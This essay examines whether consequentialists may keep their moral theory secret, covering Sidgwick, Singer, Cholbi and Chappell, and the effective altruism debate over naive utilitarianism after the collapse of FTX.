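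De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the condition. They defend Sidgwick's conclusions about secrecy and apply them to a well-known objection. In it, a surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation that she is confident will succeed. Her patient is an ideal organ donor for four other patients, who will soon die without a heart, a liver or a kidney. If she lets him die on the operating table, nobody will suspect her, and all four will live. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that, in the case as described, she ought to kill him. They say that killing him seems unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend it to others.

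The secrecy requirement is very strict. Killing the patient saves three more lives than sparing him. Suppose 3,000 people would die from avoiding hospitals if the truth came out. Then killing him has positive expected value only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 1,000. Few surgeons could be sure of that, and a surgeon who looked for such opportunities would be dangerous. On Parfit's account, a surgeon with the best dispositions would refuse, and even in the imagined case her refusal would be blameless wrongdoing.

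This lets consequentialists explain why people disapprove so strongly of the killing, since disapproving is useful. The explanation weakens the case as evidence against consequentialism, but it doesn't support consequentialism, because people might react the same way if the killing really were wrong.

Hooker, whose own rule consequentialism includes the publicity requirement, points out that if consequentialists evaluate everything directly by its consequences, including blame and punishment, an act can be right even though other people ought to blame and punish the agent for it. Sidgwick had accepted something similar about rebels. This possibility also raises again Adams's question of what it means to call an act right if people ought to teach their children not to do it, condemn it and send the surgeon to prison. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that it means only that no other act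 would have been better, but most people mean more than that by "right". The dispute has since narrowed. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that rules should constitute people's moral decision procedure. The two sides still disagree about whether public rules also determine which acts are wrong.

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the condition would rule out far too much. Nearly every moral theory, including most non-consequentialist ones, requires people to prevent a disaster when they can. But we can imagine a disaster that people can prevent only by causing some of those covered by the theory to stop being guided by it. Any theory that requires them to prevent such a disaster violates the publicity condition.

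### Cholbi's argument from benefits and burdens

Cholbi (2020), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, agrees that most of the usual objections to secrecy fail. A consequentialist need not blame people for failing to meet a standard they are not supposed to know, which answers the charge that judging them by it is unfair. An esoteric theory can still guide people indirectly, through the simpler rules they believe. Hiding the theory keeps evidence from them, but it is hard to show that a duty to share evidence always outweighs other moral duties. And anyone who insists that moral theories must be public, whatever the results, assumes that consequentialism is false. Railton had already objected that this requirement exempts the adoption and spread of moral theories from the consequentialist's usual test.

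Cholbi's own objection is about knowledge. Living by any moral theory brings people benefits and burdens, which the theory's defenders have to justify. They cannot do so without knowing how heavy the burdens are, and the people who bear them have evidence that others lack. Cholbi mentions childbirth, the death of a companion in combat and the experience of belonging to a persecuted group. He accepts that people can be wrong about their own burdens, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he finds ordinary moral demands excessive while ignoring what he demands of his clerk. But defenders of a theory need to hear from those who will live under it before they can justify its demands.

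Cholbi then extends this from the burdens to the whole theory. If people find their burdens unacceptable, the fault could lie in the theory's account of value, its standard of right action or some other part, so Cholbi concludes that all of it must be open to them.

This step is much less convincing. A government could ask people in detail how a policy affects them without telling them which moral theory it was using. Cholbi anticipates this and replies that those who accept people's testimony about their burdens have no good reason to ignore their views about the rest of the theory. But he also says that people have no special authority on the rest of the theory, which is a reason to treat those views differently from the testimony. His argument also doesn't apply to the case of complete self-effacement that Parfit described, in which everyone could have given their views before anyone forgot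 the theory.

He answers Eggleston by supposing that people who all believe a theory might agree that some of them should stop using it to make decisions, as a constitution may let a president suspend some of its provisions in an emergency. This answer fails if believing the theory would itself cause the disaster, because they would then have to give up the belief too. Cholbi's argument gives a good reason to distrust a small group that has worked out in private what everyone else should put up with. But it is about whether such a group could justify its theory, and a theory that nobody can justify might still be true.

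### Singer's advice on giving

In 1972 Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give away everything they can spare. The economist Bryan Caplan, who later debated Singer, noticed that he now seemed to ask for only about 10 per cent of income. Singer still called himself a utilitarian and did not explain the change. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suggested that Singer was concealing how much he really thought people should give, because the truth would put them off. After reading *Secrecy in consequentialism*, Caplan thought this "all but certain".

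Walker asked Singer about this in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023). Singer agreed that promoting a 10 per cent standard would be esoteric morality if it raised more money for the poor than a stricter one. But he said that if people asked why they should stop at 10 per cent, he would tell them that the figure was chosen for general acceptance and that they should give more if they were prepared to. He added that he had not endorsed that figure in recent years. In *The Life You Can Save*, he recommends a scale that rises with income to a third, and he thinks the very rich should give more than that.

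Caplan took the interview as confirmation, and he was right that Singer's public standards can be lower than what Singer thinks people ought to give. But "lie" seems too strong for a policy that Singer had explained in *One World* in 2002 and was willing to explain again to anyone who asked. His advice would be deceptive if he told people that morality required only 10 per cent. Asking for 10 per cent because people are likely to agree to it, as charities do all the time, is less clearly deceptive.

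A more lasting difficulty is that Singer's defence of secrecy makes it harder to take his public statements at face value. Walker wondered whether a society could therefore have too many consequentialists, since people who expected one another to keep such secrets would lose trust. Singer thought the danger was greatest in a mixed society, where people who saw others breaking the rules might start to think only of themselves. If nearly everyone were a utilitarian, strangers could trust one another to do the most good. A man might miss an appointment to drive a sick person to hospital, but the friend who was waiting would want him to. This resembles Sidgwick's hope for a society of enlightened utilitarians. It depends on people judging well what will do the most good, and on the friend believing the man's explanation.

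Walker said that the only noble lies he could think of had ended badly, such as official statements early in the Covid-19 pandemic that masks did not work, which may have been meant to save supplies for medical staff. He asked Singer for a historical example that had succeeded. Singer was sure some existed but could not think of one. Walker pointed out that the successful ones may have stayed hidden. If so, a utilitarian considering a noble lie has very little evidence about how often such lies work.

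## The argument among effective altruists since the collapse of FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 exposed a huge deception by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who called himself a utilitarian. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Greenberg (2024), in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, interviewed William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to start the movement. MacAskill had introduced Bankman-Fried to it in 2012, and the two had discussed "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research, and promised to give away nearly all his wealth. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay,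 because it had used their money to prop up Alameda. More than a million people could not get their money out. Three senior colleagues pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, and he appealed.

### Double or nothing

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said that, with a small caveat, he would play, and keep playing. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". The philosopher Avram Hiller quoted the exchange in a comment on Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Bankman-Fried's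 trial in 2023 that he thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility, and that he did not think utilitarians could justify rules against lying and stealing.

Suppose someone stakes everything he has on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning, ten times in a row. Each round multiplies his expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). But he has only a 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, chance of winning every round and ending up with 1,024 times what he started with, and if he loses any round he is left with nothing.

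Most people would refuse this bet because a second million does less for them than the first. A gambler who used the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake only 2 per cent of his money each time. Bankman-Fried thought donors should bet much more, because the world's problems are so large that the second billion given to charity does nearly as much good as the first. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a post on the movement's online forum, collects his statements. He told Stanford students that they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough if they thought their plan for making money had more than a 30 per cent chance of success. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had co-founded, presented his approach as "totally rational".

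This is a reasonable argument for one honest donor among many, since other people will still be giving if he fails. It doesn't apply to a bet that risks the whole world or other people's savings, because losing would leave things much worse than if he had never made the bet. The forum post points out that 80,000 Hours' advice on ambition discussed how people could protect their own finances and health if they failed, but not what might happen to their customers or to charities that depended on them.

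Bankman-Fried may have been indifferent to risk, trusted rough estimates too much, and been too willing to break norms such as the one against theft. These faults are separate, since someone can honestly gamble away his own fortune without breaking a norm, or embezzle carefully while hating risk. They also need different remedies. For the first, Hiller suggested that classical utilitarians might have to give up risk neutrality or start to discount tiny probabilities, either of which would change the theory itself. A utilitarian can correct the other two by learning to distrust his estimates and respect norms, without changing his view of what makes acts right. Most of the argument since 2022 has been about whether this is enough.

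### The first responses

MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if people at FTX had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He added that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, doubted that MacAskill believed in a simple rule against doing harm to bring about the best outcome, since he could easily think of counterexamples. Consequentialists can accept his statement only as advice about how to make decisions, because it contradicts their theory if read as a claim about what makes acts right.

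Schliesser (2022), in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, was not satisfied with this kind of answer. Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam, said that he was not blaming utilitarianism for the apparent fraud. His complaint was that utilitarians had been involved in earlier disasters, including coercive eugenics and imperialism, and had never systematically studied what went wrong. When they do look back, he wrote, they blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism. They do not ask when their theory makes a person "a danger to innocent others". He found this especially odd in a tradition that keeps returning to the question of how far it may deceive the public. (A comment on the effective altruists' forum credited his essay to Chris Bertram, and others may have picked up the mistake there.)

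One reader replied that people call eugenics and imperialism disasters because of the suffering they caused, so the criticism supports utilitarianism. But Schliesser could accept this. If believing a theory regularly leads to what the theory counts as disaster, that is evidence that it is self-effacing. Daily Nous gave the better reply that any moral theory becomes cruder when people use it outside academic philosophy, and that divine command theory has hardly done better. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo added that utilitarians had considered the risk of accepting their own theory, in their long debate over criteria of rightness and decision procedures. They had, but they mostly used invented cases, and Schliesser was asking for a study of real ones.

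### Chappell's archer

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the philosopher Richard Chappell published a defence of utilitarianism, *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (Chappell 2022), in which he compared the utilitarian to an archer on a windy day. A naive archer aims straight at the target and misses. A better one allows for the wind, so she may seem to be aiming to one side, and a master does this without thinking. None of them would do better by giving up on hitting the target. Similarly, Chappell argued, people who know that their calculations in favour of theft or murder are nearly always wrong should correct for this, and they will then find that such acts have very low expected value.

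Chappell distinguished four alternatives to naive utilitarianism. A prudent utilitarian pursues utilitarian goals by following reliable rules, as Hare recommended, because they work better than case-by-case calculation. A sophisticated utilitarian, like Railton's Juan, accepts the theory but has whatever motives he expects to be best. A self-effacing utilitarian is an ex-utilitarian who stopped believing the theory because he thought doing so would have better results. A rule utilitarian aims to follow the rules that would do the most good in some possible world, even if they don't in this one. Chappell did not count this last view as real consequentialism.

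Chappell recommended the prudent version and thought it did not need to be self-effacing. He granted that a demon could arrange things so that only archers who tried to miss would hit the target, much as Parfit's Satan punishes people for believing the best theory. But he saw no good evidence that the actual world works this way. His critics answered that FTX was such evidence, because Bankman-Fried was clever, had known about these distinctions for years, and had still done enormous harm.

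A commenter called Publius came close to Sidgwick's conclusion, suggesting that the distinctions might be too complex for much of the public and that utilitarians should perhaps not promote the theory widely. Chappell replied that utilitarians shouldn't be dishonest, and that anyone following the discussion could understand that the theory did not justify crime. This was probably true of his readers, but Bankman-Fried had understood the point and still committed crimes.

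### How much can one case show?

Critics who argue that utilitarianism is self-effacing need to show that people would do more good, by the utilitarian standard, if they believed something else. One utilitarian who did great harm isn't enough to show this, because critics must also weigh the fraud against the good done by others with similar beliefs.

A forum user called callum tried part of this calculation in the comments on Yudkowsky (2022), in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*. He divided a loss of $1 billion by 10, because FTX's customers were richer than the people the movement's charities help. The result, $100 million, was about what effective altruists claimed as their contribution to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Another user thought a divisor of 100 or 1,000 was more usual, which would reduce the loss to $10 million or $1 million. The calculation leaves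 out damage to trust, which may matter more, and the losses were much larger than $1 billion. But it shows why a utilitarian could think the fraud was appalling and still not conclude that the world would be better off without utilitarians.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued in the post that effective altruists were blaming themselves too much. Ryan Carey disagreed in the comments. He thought the case discredited utilitarianism as a decision procedure, though not as a criterion of rightness. He wrote that there had been perhaps ten frauds on this scale. Even if there was only a 50 per cent chance that act utilitarianism explained this one, he reasoned, act utilitarians were responsible for about 5 per cent of them. He guessed that one in 50 million people was a hardline act utilitarian, which would make them about a million times more likely than other people to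 commit such a fraud.

This figure is weak evidence. Any rare trait of a famous criminal will produce an enormous ratio if someone picks it out afterwards, and very few people of any belief are in a position to steal billions. Holly Elmore thought that most utilitarians already rejected case-by-case calculation, and suspected that the sudden enthusiasm for strict rules had more to do with appearances. Rob Bensinger found it strange that people would change their moral philosophy because of one event that might easily not have happened, when they already had all of human history to learn from. The case better supports the narrower claim that warnings against naive calculation sometimes fail with people who have heard them.

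### Astronomical stakes

Some invented numbers make Chappell's argument easier to assess. Suppose a rough calculation shows that a fraud would do 100 units of good, but such calculations are right only 1 time in 50, and a failed fraud does 20 units of harm. The expected value is then 100 × 1/50 − 20 × 49/50 = 2 − 19.6, or −17.6. Both the naive and the prudent utilitarian want to maximise expected value, but the naive one goes ahead because he trusts the rough calculation, while the prudent one refuses because he accounts for how often such calculations are wrong.

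If the prize rises to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the sum becomes 200 − 19.6, or +180.4, and the prudent utilitarian seems to have a reason to commit the fraud. The forum user freedomandutility raised this problem in a comment on Chappell's post. Some effective altruists think that preventing human extinction would make an almost unlimited number of future lives possible. Freedomandutility was "pretty sure" that many prudent utilitarians with this view would still endorse stealing money to fund AI safety research, especially if they thought the danger was close.

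Chappell replied that high stakes make it more important to choose prudently, and that in the real world stealing does not increase the money available for a cause. In the example, this means that the loss grows along with the prize, because the more the movement's work is worth, the more a failure could destroy. If the loss from failure is 2,000 instead of 20, the expected value is 200 − 1,960, or −1,760. FTX fits this fairly well. Its collapse wiped out a fund that Bankman-Fried had set up to reduce the risk of extinction, and MacAskill told Greenberg that at the time he saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that it would end effective altruism altogether.

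But the loss need not grow in proportion. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years has little reason to worry about his movement's reputation in twenty. A prudent utilitarian could also argue that estimates of enormous prizes usually depend on more guesswork, so they should be right less often. If an estimate of 10,000 is right only 1 time in 5,000, the expected gain is again 2 units, and the fraud is a bad bet even if the possible loss has not grown. These claims are sensible, but they are empirical, and the person deciding whether they hold in a particular case may be the one tempted to steal.

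### Clever people and professed constraints

Jan Kulveit, who also commented on Yudkowsky's post, worried about how this temptation works among clever people. He said he would trust someone like Parfit to be guided directly by consequences, but if the ablest people can do without rules, doing without them becomes a sign of ability, and being a "hardcore" consequentialist starts to look "sort of cool". Yudkowsky agreed. He thought a perfectly rational being with good aims would not need moral rules, because it could work out for itself when to act as they require, but some people who hear this decide they must be able to do the same. He thought the idea was dangerous to such people but too important to keep completely secret, and he did not know how to resolve this difficulty, which Sidgwick's "enlightened few" also raise.

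Kulveit also complained that utilitarians could defend themselves too easily by saying that nobody is a naive utilitarian. People may reject the label and still make the mistake. The word "naive" is ambiguous. According to the EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, a naive consequentialist may be someone who thinks he should always be motivated to do what the theory requires, or someone who overlooks the less obvious consequences of his acts. Chappell's prudent utilitarian considers those consequences, but he still has utilitarian aims.

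Kulveit also worried that a consequentialist who rejects moral constraints has a reason to pretend to accept them, because people will then trust him. Before FTX he had thought this sounded like an example from a philosophy paper. Bankman-Fried may have done this. Soon after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he said yes. Many readers took this as an admission that he had never believed in effective altruism. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Eden Lin pointed out that the two had just been discussing an earlier conversation, in which Bankman-Fried had said that people should not do unethical things for the greater good. On Lin's reading, that statement was the front, and Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere utilitarian throughout. Others disputed this reading, but it fits Ellison's testimony.

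Chappell faced the same suspicion. A critic told him that a utilitarian would say utilitarianism forbids fraud, even if he didn't believe it, to protect the movement. Chappell answered that he had defended the same view in his doctoral thesis a decade earlier, when there was no scandal to contain. This is good evidence of his sincerity. But people who say they accept moral constraints usually can't prove that they will keep them, and the problem is worse for utilitarians if their theory sometimes recommends lying about it.

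### Did Bankman-Fried calculate?

MacAskill said little in public for over a year. He explained in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill 2024) that lawyers and investigators hired by one of his charities had advised him to keep quiet. In the interview Greenberg released in April 2024, he said he had feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet called something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". No such spreadsheet emerged, and he had come to think that naive utilitarianism was not the direct cause of the fraud. He said the fraud had a terrible expected value by any standard, including a utilitarian one. He had also read *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that offenders rarely weigh costs and benefits and often don't see their actions as fraud. MacAskill's main lesson was that companies need proper oversight, whatever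 their founders believe.

The point about expected value is weaker than it looks, because a fraud can be a terrible bet even if someone calculated that it was a good one. A forum user called Jason also doubted that an amoral person who calculated well would be honest. In a comment on Greenberg's forum post about the interview, *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024), he imagined an exchange that secretly puts 40 per cent of its customers' money into stocks and bonds. Even if these lost between a quarter and half their value, the exchange could repay 80 to 90 per cent of deposits, so it would fail only if nearly everyone wanted their money back during a crash. Another user thought Jason was underestimating bank runs. Even so, his example is a problem for anyone who expects calculation alone to rule out all fraud, not just reckless fraud.

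Carey, replying in the same discussion, agreed with MacAskill that a detailed calculation was unlikely. But he thought Soltes's usual explanation did not seem to fit, because the other defendants had said they knew they were doing wrong. He thought a major factor was that Bankman-Fried did not take moral constraints seriously, and he quoted Bankman-Fried's argument from May 2012 that stealing might sometimes be justified in the abstract but "in practice it basically never is", because it breaks a rule that society cares about and leads to consequences such as jail.

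This sounds like Chappell's prudent utilitarianism, but it lacks an important part of it. Bankman-Fried did not say, at least in this passage, that his own judgement about when stealing was worthwhile might be unreliable. His reason not to steal was that other people would punish him. A utilitarian who obeys a rule only to avoid punishment will break it when he is confident that he won't be caught, which is when he most needs to distrust himself. According to MacAskill, Bankman-Fried had once seen an essay by Yudkowsky that made the argument about unreliable judgement, and had commented that it was obvious.

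Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism had probably contributed less directly, by giving him enormous ambitions and a justification for taking more risk than most people would, and by making others trust him. This seems more plausible than either a careful calculation or no influence at all. MacAskill had allowed for something similar, worrying that Bankman-Fried's good works might have made him feel entitled to do wrong, and that he had paid too little attention to possible bad outcomes.

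Chappell accepted MacAskill's account and blamed Bankman-Fried's overconfidence about business and risk, which Chappell distinguished from confidence in a moral theory. Another commenter suggested that utilitarians might be slightly more likely than others to do harm for the sake of good ends. Chappell replied that discouraging true beliefs because of a faint fear that they go along with bad behaviour was itself a kind of naive instrumentalism. He thought people worried about reckless calculation should warn against that rather than against utilitarianism.

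This is quite a strong reply to Sidgwick. Someone who hides a moral theory because he guesses that it will do harm is also breaking a reliable rule, that of honesty, on the basis of a rough estimate. But Chappell cannot treat the rule as absolute. If there were good evidence that belief in utilitarianism did serious harm, his own theory would require him to discourage it. The complaint also won't persuade people who think the theory is false, since they would not be discouraging a true belief.

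Criticism of effective altruism revived in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic, some of whose founders had links to the movement, went public on the day Netflix released a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argued that technology founders had repackaged ideas from development economics and used promises of future giving to excuse reckless ways of making money. She did not discuss whether utilitarians should believe or promote their theory. But her argument describes one way an altruistic creed could do harm even if its followers never made a naive calculation, because a reputation for generosity can make other people less careful. MacAskill had feared this in November 2022, when he wrote that he would be ashamed if the goodwill attached to his ideas had "laundered fraud".
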